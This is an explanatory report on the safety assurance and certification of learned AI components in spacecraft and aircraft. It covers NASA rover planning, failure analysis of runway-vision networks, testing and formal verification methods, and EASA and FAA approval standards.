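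The cause was a *deadlock*, in which tasks wait for one another and none can continue. It came from a timing error between two parts of the program that were exchanging information. A separate group of researchers later looked for the error without help from the team that had diagnosed it. They read the code, picked out a suspicious section, made a model of it and found the deadlock with a model checker. The error had the same pattern as one that the earlier checks had found, so searching the whole program for that pattern might have caught it before launch.

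By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, 3,000 clean runs would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 ends in deadlock. Yet the software deadlocked during its first run in space. The ground runs were probably too short or their timing differed from that in flight, though the team may have been very unlucky.

The team judged it safe to continue without first repairing the program. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Remote Agent controlled the probe for another six hours that Friday, and the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives. Nicola Muscettola, one of the researchers, said the bug showed why they had needed a test in space. The probe suited such a test because its ion engine pushes so gently that running it a few hours too long does little harm.

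### Mars drives planned by a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that JPL engineers had planned with Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, which ran on Earth. The engineers gave the model orbital images, slope data and information from years of driving the rover. It identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote a series of *waypoints* (fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions) in the command language that human planners use. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

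Engineers ran Perseverance's AI-planned drive commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

People helped plan the Perseverance rover's AI-generated routes, although JPL describes them as safe routes created "without the input of human route planners". By Anthropic's account, the rover's drivers made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which the model hadn't received, showed them sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that they also planned the first stretch of the second drive themselves. The rover's self-driving software chose the exact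 path between waypoints, but only inside zones that the plan allowed.

The engineers verified two sets of commands. They didn't have to decide whether the model was reliable, because a bad route spotted before it was sent would have done no harm. Checking each output is a sensible way to use a learned component whose failure modes nobody can list, provided that people have time to do it and the simulation includes the relevant dangers. Soft sand, which permanently trapped the rover Spirit in 2009, is a difficult case because it can look firm in a picture.

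Approving the model would require much more evidence. Even if both routes had needed no changes, two successes would show with 95% confidence only that at least 22% of its routes were sound. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that engineers expect the method to halve planning time. Planners would save less time if they had to examine each route as carefully as they did in this trial. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described NASA as testing the tool.

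### Learned software on board

Engineers can't check each output in this way when the software makes decisions on the spacecraft. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes On Board Planner, a program that has adjusted Perseverance's schedule since October 2023 to account for conditions on Mars and how long each activity really takes. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the program has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. Software can do this kind of scheduling with explicit rules, as Remote Agent did, so the planner's success is not in itself evidence that learned components are safe to use on board.

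Some satellites have run neural networks in orbit for jobs where mistakes do little harm. The European satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used one to discard cloudy pictures, so a wrong answer might lose a good picture but could not endanger the satellite. Driving a rover is riskier. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers connected a learned path planner to a modified version of Perseverance's flight software and tried it on Earth, using a test rover with the same wheels and suspension design as Perseverance. The network rated the hazard at each point in a camera image, and the flight software projected those ratings onto the ground ahead to choose a path.

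The small computer on the test rover wasn't powerful enough to run the network, so a separate machine did the calculations and sent back the results. A rover on Mars would need a computer that could do this on board, within its power supply and despite the radiation. As fault protection, the engineers set a maximum hazard rating, and the software reports a fault if the rover would have to exceed it. But this works only when the network rates hazards correctly. If it gives soft sand a low rating, the software won't report that danger.

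## Finding the failure modes of learned components

Engineers can't find a neural network's failure modes by examining its parts, but they can list the ways its output might be wrong and then look for the conditions that produce each kind of error. They have several methods for finding those conditions, all with serious blind spots.

A neural network that finds a runway in camera images could let an airliner land without radio beacons on the ground. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. In one possible design, a camera in the nose takes ten pictures a second. The network's weights are frozen, and for each picture it outputs the positions of the runway's four corners and a confidence score. Ordinary software works out the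 aeroplane's position from the corners and passes it to the autopilot.

### An FMEA that starts from the outputs

To adapt an FMEA to the network, engineers treat the whole of it as one part and ask what each kind of bad output would do to the aeroplane:

| Output failure | What the autopilot receives | Possible effect on the aeroplane | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed runway | No position | An abandoned approach, or loss of guidance close to the ground | The missing output |
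| False runway | A believable position relative to a road or taxiway | It lines up with the wrong surface | A map or satellite navigation |
| Biased position | A position shifted the same way in every frame | It lands to one side of the runway, or off it | Another sensor, since successive frames agree |
| Late output | The right position for an earlier moment | Corrections come late and may overshoot | A timer |
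| Confident error | A wrong position marked as reliable | Later software gives it too much weight | Nothing in the output itself |

Engineers then quantify the effects. Suppose the aeroplane knows its heading from other instruments, and the network places the runway 0.2 degrees too far left. From 3 km away, that error shifts the calculated position about 10 metres sideways, on a runway that may be 45 metres wide. If an output arrives half a second late at 140 knots, the aeroplane has flown another 36 metres.

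The severity of a failure depends on when it happens. If the network fails to detect the runway from 3 km away, the crew can usually climb and try again. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the FAA of a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and three networks to keep an aeroplane on the runway centreline after touchdown. The study classes both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic.

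Paul and colleagues traced those two conditions down to the network. It might give wrong positions when noise or tilt distorts an image in ways the training data didn't include. It might also produce nothing if the camera changes after an update or recalibration and a filter rejects its images. They also counted a wrong answer to an ordinary new image as a failure, even though nobody expects a network to be right every time. They didn't claim their list was complete, and noted that completeness is hard to prove for a system that works in the real world.

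Analysts can still list suspected causes of a network's failures, such as low sun, a wet runway or a dirty lens. Engineers have to test these guesses, because they aren't based on knowledge of the parts as entries in a hardware FMEA would be.

### Errors that come in runs

One wrong frame does little harm if the autopilot smooths its inputs. Suppose it can tolerate two wrong frames in a row but not three, and the network gets one frame in 1,000 wrong. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the errors are independent, three in a row occur

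36,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000036 times an hour,

or about once in 28,000 hours. But if each error has a 50% chance of being followed by another, they occur

36,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9 times an hour.

That is 250,000 times as often, although the network is right on 99.9% of frames in both cases. (A run of four wrong frames contains two sets of three, so the nine sets come from four or five separate episodes.)

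The second calculation is closer to what engineers should expect. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever caused the network's error in one is probably still there in the next. Testers therefore need recorded sequences as well as single pictures, and should report both how often errors occur and how long they last.

For the same reason, extra cameras help less than they seem to. The system that Paul and colleagues designed announces a failure when all three cameras' outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if the same glare misleads three networks trained on the same pictures, their outputs may agree. Engineers already know this common-cause problem from pitot tubes, but it is harder to rule out here because nobody can say in advance which scenes will cause it.

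### Stating where the network is meant to work

Before engineers can look for failures, they have to specify the range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. This range is called the component's *operational design domain*. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of the component's possible inputs. For the runway network, engineers might specify distances from 300 metres to 5 km, a minimum visibility, a range of sun angles and a list of runway surfaces.

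EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the domain of the learned component inside it, and the component's domain needs more detail. For example, a pilot may only need to know that the system is for use in daylight, but someone collecting training images needs to know the height of the sun, its angle to the camera and how often each combination occurs.

EASA doesn't prescribe a way to get from the operating conditions of the whole system to those of its learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Developers identify the users, describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate, break its job into functions, and then derive the ranges and distributions for the learned part. The researchers tried this on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural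 networks to compress its data, and defined the operating domain in more detail than others had for the same task. They didn't test whether a network built this way fails less often.

The domain can only include conditions that somebody thought of. A talk abstract, *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, describes characterising the domain accurately as a central challenge. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which offers a public set of runway images, earlier runway-vision projects typically relied on private data or a single simulator and rarely described their domain in detail. Without that detail, an outsider can't tell which conditions a good score covers.

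### Checking that the data cover the domain

Engineers next compare their images with the domain. They divide each condition into bands and count the images in each combination. Eight conditions with five bands each would make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, so even 180,000 images would leave more than half of them empty. Covering every pair of bands from different conditions is much easier, since there are only 700. But images that cover every pair may still leave out a combination of three, such as low sun, a wet runway and faded paint.

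Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested tools for this kind of check in a two-year research project managed by EASA (*MLEAP*). They identified more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Methods that gave useful information about tables of numbers or images didn't necessarily work on speech. The team also tried two ways to compensate for unbalanced data in a collision-avoidance network, but neither clearly improved its results on new data.

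A coverage check can also pass when the labels are wrong. Suppose a survey put one corner of a runway five metres out of place. The network would learn the error, and testing would not reveal it, however many images were added, if the test labels came from the same survey. This is one cause of the biased position in the FMEA.

### Tests on held-out images

The most common test is to run the network on images that developers kept out of training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that, in practice, assurance of a network often relies on this test alone.

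The data that Paul and colleagues used show why the average isn't enough. Other researchers had collected simulated images from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B as it moved along a runway. They trained five networks to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the centreline and its heading. Four of the networks were each trained on about 45,000 images from a different kind of lighting, and the fifth was trained on all 179,327. The table gives each network's error on about 6,600 new images from each kind of lighting. Lower scores are better, but they combine squared errors in distance and angle, so they don't convert into metres.

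| Trained on | Tested on morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained in all four conditions has an average score of 6.4, which does not represent its performance in any one of them. Its error is four to six times as large at night as by day. It still performs better at night than the network trained only on night images, so adding more night images alone might not solve the problem.

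Counting images can also overstate the evidence, because frames from the same approach are not independent. Suppose the runway network makes no errors on 27,000 new frames. If the frames were independent, the 3/T rule would support an error rate below 1 in 9,000 frames. But at ten frames a second, 27,000 frames may come from just 15 three-minute approaches. Fifteen approaches without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 18% of approaches would contain one. Testers should also hold out whole approaches, and preferably whole airports. If they split the frames at random, the network will have trained on near-copies of the test images.

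Testers can find confident errors by checking a network's uncertainty estimates on held-out images. If the network predicts 1,000 positions, each with a range estimated to have a 95% chance of containing the true position, about 50 true positions should fall outside their ranges. If 150 do, the network is overconfident. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) describes a runway network trained to estimate its uncertainty and evaluates both the accuracy and the narrowness of its ranges. Testers need to repeat such checks for each kind of lighting, since overconfidence at night can cancel out underconfidence by day in the combined results.

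### Generalisation bounds and code coverage

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, engineers count the number *N* of networks that training could have produced. With *n* independent training images, they can be 95% confident that the share of wrong answers on new images exceeds the share in training by no more than

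√((ln *N* + 3) ÷ 2*n*)

The small network trained in all four conditions has about 2,300 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, ln *N* is about 51,000, and the limit is 38 percentage points. For a network with a million weights and the same images, the limit is about 790 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Galibert and colleagues tried several tighter formulas and found a similar pattern, with bounds that were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some of the measures used in such bounds even gave better values for networks that did worse on new data.

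An ordinary held-out test usually gives a stronger result. Engineers finalize one network before testing it on the new images, so *N* is 1, and 26,396 independent images bring the limit below one percentage point. Both calculations assume that images in service will resemble those in the sample, so neither gives any information about performance in snow if the sample contains no snow.

Code coverage is much easier to achieve for a neural network than for conventional software, and much less informative. The network's program repeats the same arithmetic for every picture, so testers could reach full coverage with one photograph of an empty field. This would help them find unused code or a programming slip, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and the coverage score would be the same if every weight were wrong.

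### Disturbing the images

In a *robustness test*, engineers alter an image slightly and measure how much the network's output changes. They might blur the image, darken it, tilt it or add raindrops, and require the predicted runway corners to stay within two pixels of their original positions. Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes to pixels from changes to objects, whole scenes and longer scenarios. A network that tolerates random noise can still fail when a lorry is parked beside the runway.

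These tests need a starting image and a list of disturbances, and they show which disturbances affect the network's output near that image. They can't reveal a mistake that the network makes consistently, so a network that places every runway ten pixels too far left, whether the image is bright or dark, would pass.

The worst disturbance is often one that testers would not think to list. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used an automated search to find changes to the pixels in the input images that made a neural network steer a simulated aeroplane off the paved surface of a taxiway. The network was most vulnerable in the gaps between the centreline dashes. The study proposed skid marks and reflective puddles as more realistic disturbances for later tests.

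### Searching simulations for failures

Aviation researchers developed this kind of search for collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. Large airliners carry one called TCAS, and the FAA sponsored a successor, ACAS X. In nearly six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had about 20% fewer near collisions than TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). About one encounter in 5,700 still ended with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers wanted to know how those happened, but finding them through random simulation was slow.

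*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for failures. A simulator uses a statistical model of US radar data to start two aircraft on paths likely to bring them close together. At each step, the search program picks a number that determines the simulator's chance events. It earns a large reward if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise loses more points the farther apart they pass. It also loses points for improbable events. Three events with a one-in-ten chance each have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so they lose it fewer points than a single one-in-a-million event. Over many runs, the program repeats choices that scored well while still trying new ones. It then outputs the most likely path to failure it has found, which engineers can replay.

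The version of ACAS X under test used tables that engineers had calculated in advance, not a neural network. The search program can also be applied to a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the tested software works inside. The same researchers also ran two simulators side by side and searched for cases in which one system failed and the other didn't. This would be a good regression test for a retrained network, because it looks directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

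*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest public account of a search for failures in a vision network. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, used a wing-mounted camera to keep an aeroplane on a runway's centreline. Boeing gave the researchers the network without describing its training images, so they didn't know where its weak points might be.

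One set of flight simulator tests varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aeroplane's starting position. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the aeroplane started up to eight metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

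TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly at two or three o'clock on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aeroplane's own shadow entered the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every run passed, so the steering software hadn't caused the failures.

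This is close to what an FMEA needs. The researchers identified a cause (the shadow), an output failure (a wrong position) and an effect (leaving the centreline) without tracing the failure through the weights. A person still had to look at the pictures and suggest the shadow as the cause.

Retraining on an equally large but more varied set of images raised the pass rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. A second version, trained on images spread more evenly over the conditions, passed 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Both versions were more consistent through the day, but the second still failed at the intersection, so the researchers next tried adding images from that stretch of runway.

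None of these percentages is a failure rate for real flights. Many of the starting positions were deliberately awkward, which makes the results look worse, but the retrained networks were tested with the same program that generated their new training images, which makes the results look better. This study used X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, as did Paul and colleagues for their pictures, so both would miss a failure that depends on something X-Plane doesn't draw. A search may also find no failures because it stopped too soon.

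### Proofs about a network

*Formal verification* can establish that no failure of a particular kind exists. Engineers state a property, such as "if no pixel changes by more than one brightness level, the runway corner moves by less than two pixels". A program called a solver then searches for an input that violates the property, and it either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

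Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For example, a tiny network with two of these units could calculate max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). A solver can prove that its output never exceeds 1 by considering three cases. When *x* is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is *x*. Above 1, both are on and the output is 1. These cases cover every number, so the proof holds even for inputs that nobody tested.

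With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a solver called Reluplex could avoid checking most of them. They applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the drone member of the ACAS X family. The ACAS Xu tables took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers had trained 45 networks of 300 units each to imitate them in under three megabytes. Reluplex proved some of the desired properties, found inputs that violated others and didn't finish some checks in the time allowed. But each of those networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, while a camera image has thousands.

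The researchers who trained the five taxiing networks shrank the pictures so that they could check the networks with Marabou, a later solver. They cropped out the sky and the aeroplane's nose, and reduced the rest to a grey image of 128 by 256 pixels. They then divided this into 128 squares and kept one number for each, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Each network receives only these 8 by 16 values, so it can't use any finer detail. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover the shrinking step, so engineers have to check that too.

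A proof about pixels covers an enormous number of nearly identical images. If each of the 128 pixels can go up or down by one brightness level or stay the same, there are 3¹²⁸ possible images, or about 10⁶¹. To a person, they all look like the same picture of the same runway in the same weather. According to Galibert and colleagues, most robustness properties that engineers can currently prove are local in this way, except in some networks with few inputs. Most of the tools are still academic. Some methods use safe approximations instead of exact calculations to handle larger networks, but they may fail to prove a true property.

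*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) seeks to prove that an aeroplane guided by a camera and a neural network will reach the runway. The paper describes two obstacles. Nobody has a mathematical model of exactly what a camera will see from each position, and solvers can handle only simple statements about a network's inputs and outputs. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore combined the landing network with a model that links the aeroplane's position to the image, and broke the question into several that existing solvers could answer. The proof depends on how accurate the image model is, so it doesn't cover glare if the model leaves glare out.

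Industry has started with easier applications. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long an aircraft's mechanical bearings will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so there is more time to check a strange result than there would be if the network were part of an autopilot.

### Using the methods together

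Suppose a simulator search shows that the runway network mistakes a wet taxiway for the runway when the sun is low. Engineers can exclude those conditions from the operational design domain, or collect suitable images and retrain the network. If they retrain, they should look for failures that the old version didn't have, and test both versions on approaches that weren't used to develop either. The images that exposed the fault are now training data, so good results on them are weak evidence that the fault is fixed. A solver might then show that small changes in brightness don't alter the corrected outputs.

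Galibert and colleagues also recommend combining methods. In their comparison, statistical tests are suited to assessing bias and variance, and formal methods to determining which states a system can reach. They would consider relying on field trials and expert judgement only where a failure would do little harm.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes monitoring the internal features that a runway network calculates from an image before giving its answer. If engineers could identify the features that represent a runway's edges, they might notice when the network was relying on something else. That would bring the analysis closer to a classical FMEA, although identifying a feature doesn't show how often it will lead to a wrong answer.

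*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA study of verification methods that ran from 2021 to 2024, concluded that safety-critical use of learned components needs significant advances in both assurance and certification. It recommended new standards written for AI and better ways to manage the uncertainty in AI outputs. Two years earlier, NASA's Agogino and colleagues had listed the kinds of evidence an applicant should supply, but they did not say how much would be enough for a component whose failure could kill people.

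## Approval standards for learned components

The FAA and EASA approve conventional airborne software under DO-178C, a standard that assumes people wrote the program. They have no equivalent standard for neural networks yet and have approved very few. EASA is drafting general rules, the FAA is working through individual projects, and an industry committee has spent seven years on a standard that both agencies might accept.

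### Where the chain of requirements breaks

DO-178C relies on engineers linking code to requirements, which they can't do for a neural network's weights. They can still write an overall requirement, such as "place the runway's corners within two pixels", but training replaces the detailed requirements beneath it. Paul and colleagues, citing the FAA, treat the algorithm that a network learns as equivalent to its detailed requirements. Checking the flight software against that algorithm shows whether the computer runs the trained network faithfully, but not whether the network learned the right thing.

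Abnormal inputs cause a similar problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification covers invalid inputs and degraded sensors as well as normal operation. A programmer can write and test a separate branch of code for a blank camera image, but a network may output four runway corners for that image unless its developers trained it to do otherwise or added a filter to screen its inputs.

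SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compared existing standards with how developers build learned systems. The report concluded that those standards could not give enough confidence on their own, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

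### EASA's levels of AI

EASA first sorts applications by how they share the work with people. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels. The landing examples here are invented:

| Level | Division of work | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting recorded landing data |
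| 1 | The system assists a person, who decides | Outlining the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | The system decides or acts under a person's oversight | Steering the aeroplane while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | The system acts with little or no human intervention | Landing with nobody at the controls |

EASA adjusts its requirements to both the AI level and the assurance level, because the AI level doesn't measure how much harm a failure could do. A runway outline is only level 1, but a pilot who follows a wrong one in thick fog could crash.

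Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only neural networks that are trained on examples with known answers before installation and that do not need assurance level A or B. A maker cannot justify a lower level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

### From training data to the flight computer

EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V: they work down one side from the aircraft's needs to the code, then up the other side, testing larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway network, the steps would be:

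1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the landing system, including its accuracy and its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label images, record where each came from, and check that the collection is correct, complete and representative of real approaches.
3. They train the network and record the data and settings, so that they can later trace a fault in one version to its cause.
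4. They test the trained network on independent images, estimate how well it will do on new ones, and measure how much small disturbances change its answers.
5. They convert the network into software for the flight computer and show that its performance has survived the conversion.
6. They test the software, and then the whole landing system, against the original requirements.

The fifth step matters because developers train networks on powerful machines and often have to shrink them to run on an aircraft's computer. Suppose the weights in the network's first layer lie between −1 and 1, and engineers store each in eight bits, which allows 256 values. Rounding can then shift a weight by up to 0.004, so a unit that adds up 128 inputs, each between 0 and 1, could be wrong by as much as 0.5. The rounding errors usually cancel, leaving an error nearer 0.01, but engineers can only find out whether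 any image produces a larger error by testing on the real computer. EASA also wants the maker to reassess the evidence whenever it changes the computer.

The fourth step is harder to satisfy because EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on new data, and its own research project found such limits inconclusive for deep networks. Developers will probably have to rely mainly on large, varied sets of test images, which EASA also allows as evidence.

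EASA prefers that developers check the finished network rather than trust the software that trained it. Developers who want credit for the training software must qualify that software too. EASA's 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to AI tools that engineers use on the ground, which may need no qualification if someone independently verifies everything they produce. NASA's engineers followed this principle when they simulated each AI-planned Mars drive before sending it.

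### Explanations and monitoring in service

EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough detail to work out why a version of the network behaves as it does. Pilots need shorter explanations, such as the network's confidence and the runway outline drawn over the camera picture, in time to use them. Developers can also produce a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. A heat map might show that the network was relying on a car park beside the runway, but even if the map highlights the runway, the network's position estimate could still be wrong. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain the network.

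The aircraft also has to record data about the network's use for accident investigators and for the maker's continuing checks. The maker must be able to detect any decline in performance, which might happen, for example, because airports have repainted their markings or a new camera produces slightly different colours. DO-178C has no equivalent requirements, because conventional code doesn't depend on how closely the world resembles a set of training images.

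### The European proposals

None of this is yet a general legal requirement. EASA set out objectives for levels 1 and 2 in its March 2024 concept paper but stated that they were not definitive guidance. EASA can still make the objectives binding on a particular applicant through *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for certification projects that requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper.

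EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. The proposed rules cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon belonged to the group that helped draft them, so EASA and the FAA are less separate than their methods suggest.

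The proposal sets out a general framework that doesn't yet apply to any specific part of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the framework into the regulations for each area (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when AVweb reported on the agency's progress in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

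The technical guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, level 3 systems, including those with no person present, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the W well, because step 2 assumes a fixed set of labelled examples. An agent that learns by trial and error generates its own data in a simulator, so an assessor would also have to judge the simulator and the reward. With this draft, EASA has begun to work out what evidence it would want for such agents, but it has not agreed to certify them.

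### ARP6983/ED-324, the unfinished standard

The joint committee's main task is to write a standard that SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The committee hopes that both authorities will accept it, as they accept DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management.

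The draft keeps the existing standards and fills the gap between them. Engineers still assess hazards at the aircraft level and develop the final code under DO-178C. Between these two steps, they treat the network and the data processing it needs as one unit, called a *machine learning constituent*. For the runway network, this unit would include the program that crops and shrinks each picture. This boundary is sensible because a network that passed every test could still fail in flight if the aircraft prepared its pictures differently.

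Engineers first write the learned component's requirements and design its layout. They then validate those requirements, manage the data, train the model, and verify the data and the model against the requirements. After that, they implement the model and check that it performs in the complete system as it did after training. Testing the software alone can't confirm this, because the model's performance also depends on the sensors and equipment around it.

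The first issue has several exclusions:

- Engineers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C.
- It covers only supervised learning, and the model can't keep learning in service.
- It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

A traffic detector could therefore meet the standard even if pilots misread its display or an attacker could deceive its camera. Its maker would have to deal with both dangers under other rules.

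The committee intended to publish ED-324 in June 2026. It had about 1,800 comments to resolve from SAE International's first ballot, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation in August 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still listed ED-324 among standards under development. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page showed it as a draft with a new target date of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

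EASA and the FAA therefore had no final text to accept as a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might not arrive in time for its rulemaking, and wanted it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management. The FAA had a more fundamental objection, that the draft focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they install.

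### The FAA's case-by-case approach

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA proposes to use existing methods and develop new ones only where those clearly don't work. It would start with frozen networks in jobs where mistakes do little harm, and it suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because designers must remain responsible for the AI's behaviour.

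When existing rules don't cover part of a project, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed solution in an *issue paper*. Collins Aerospace used this process for a network that recommends a cruising altitude. Conventional software could already calculate the altitude, but the network did it with less computation. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, and the pilot could ignore it, so the function needed only level D.

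Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how this evidence would show compliance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports from an industry panel that, according to Kyle Ford of Collins, the company chose a modest function to test the certification path and had worked with the FAA for more than a year. That is a long time for a function whose failure would have little effect, though later applicants may be able to reuse some of the method.

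The FAA has also told industry which properties of a finished network it wants to see measured. For the runway network, these would be:

| Property | Question for the runway network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its answers match the labelled corners? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside its operational design domain, and outside it? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be on new approaches? |
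| Confidence | How good is the statistical evidence for that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How far do the corners move if the image changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the images cover all the inputs it is meant to handle? |

Applicants would set requirements for each property and then show that the installed system meets them. The last property concerns the data, so even this approach covers more than the network's outputs.

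### An argument for a level A network

The FAA's newest published work on the subject is the July 2026 study by Paul and colleagues, which doesn't represent FAA policy. They asked how one could argue that a learned component was safe enough for level A, which EASA won't yet consider and the draft standard excludes. Their example was the hypothetical three-camera system for steering an aeroplane after touchdown.

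They built the argument from three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that doesn't fit existing standards. Each property is a claim, supported by premises that engineers have to prove separately:

| Property | Claim | Evidence needed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements correctly and completely describe what users want | Reviewed requirements, and development data that match the expected conditions | How to test whether data represent complicated conditions |
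| Correctness | The component meets its requirements in foreseeable conditions | Checks on training, and tests of the network before and after installation | How to give the network a failure probability |
| Innocuity | Nothing beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect | A list of the component's failure conditions and a requirement that counters each one | Whether the list is complete, and how to detect failures in use |

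The Correctness tests need data withheld from the developers, and have to cover both the trained network and the version on the aircraft's computer.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers can't find and remove the unneeded parts of a network as they can with code. Paul and colleagues therefore list everything the component might do that could endanger the aeroplane. If each item has a requirement that counters it, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, provided the list is complete.

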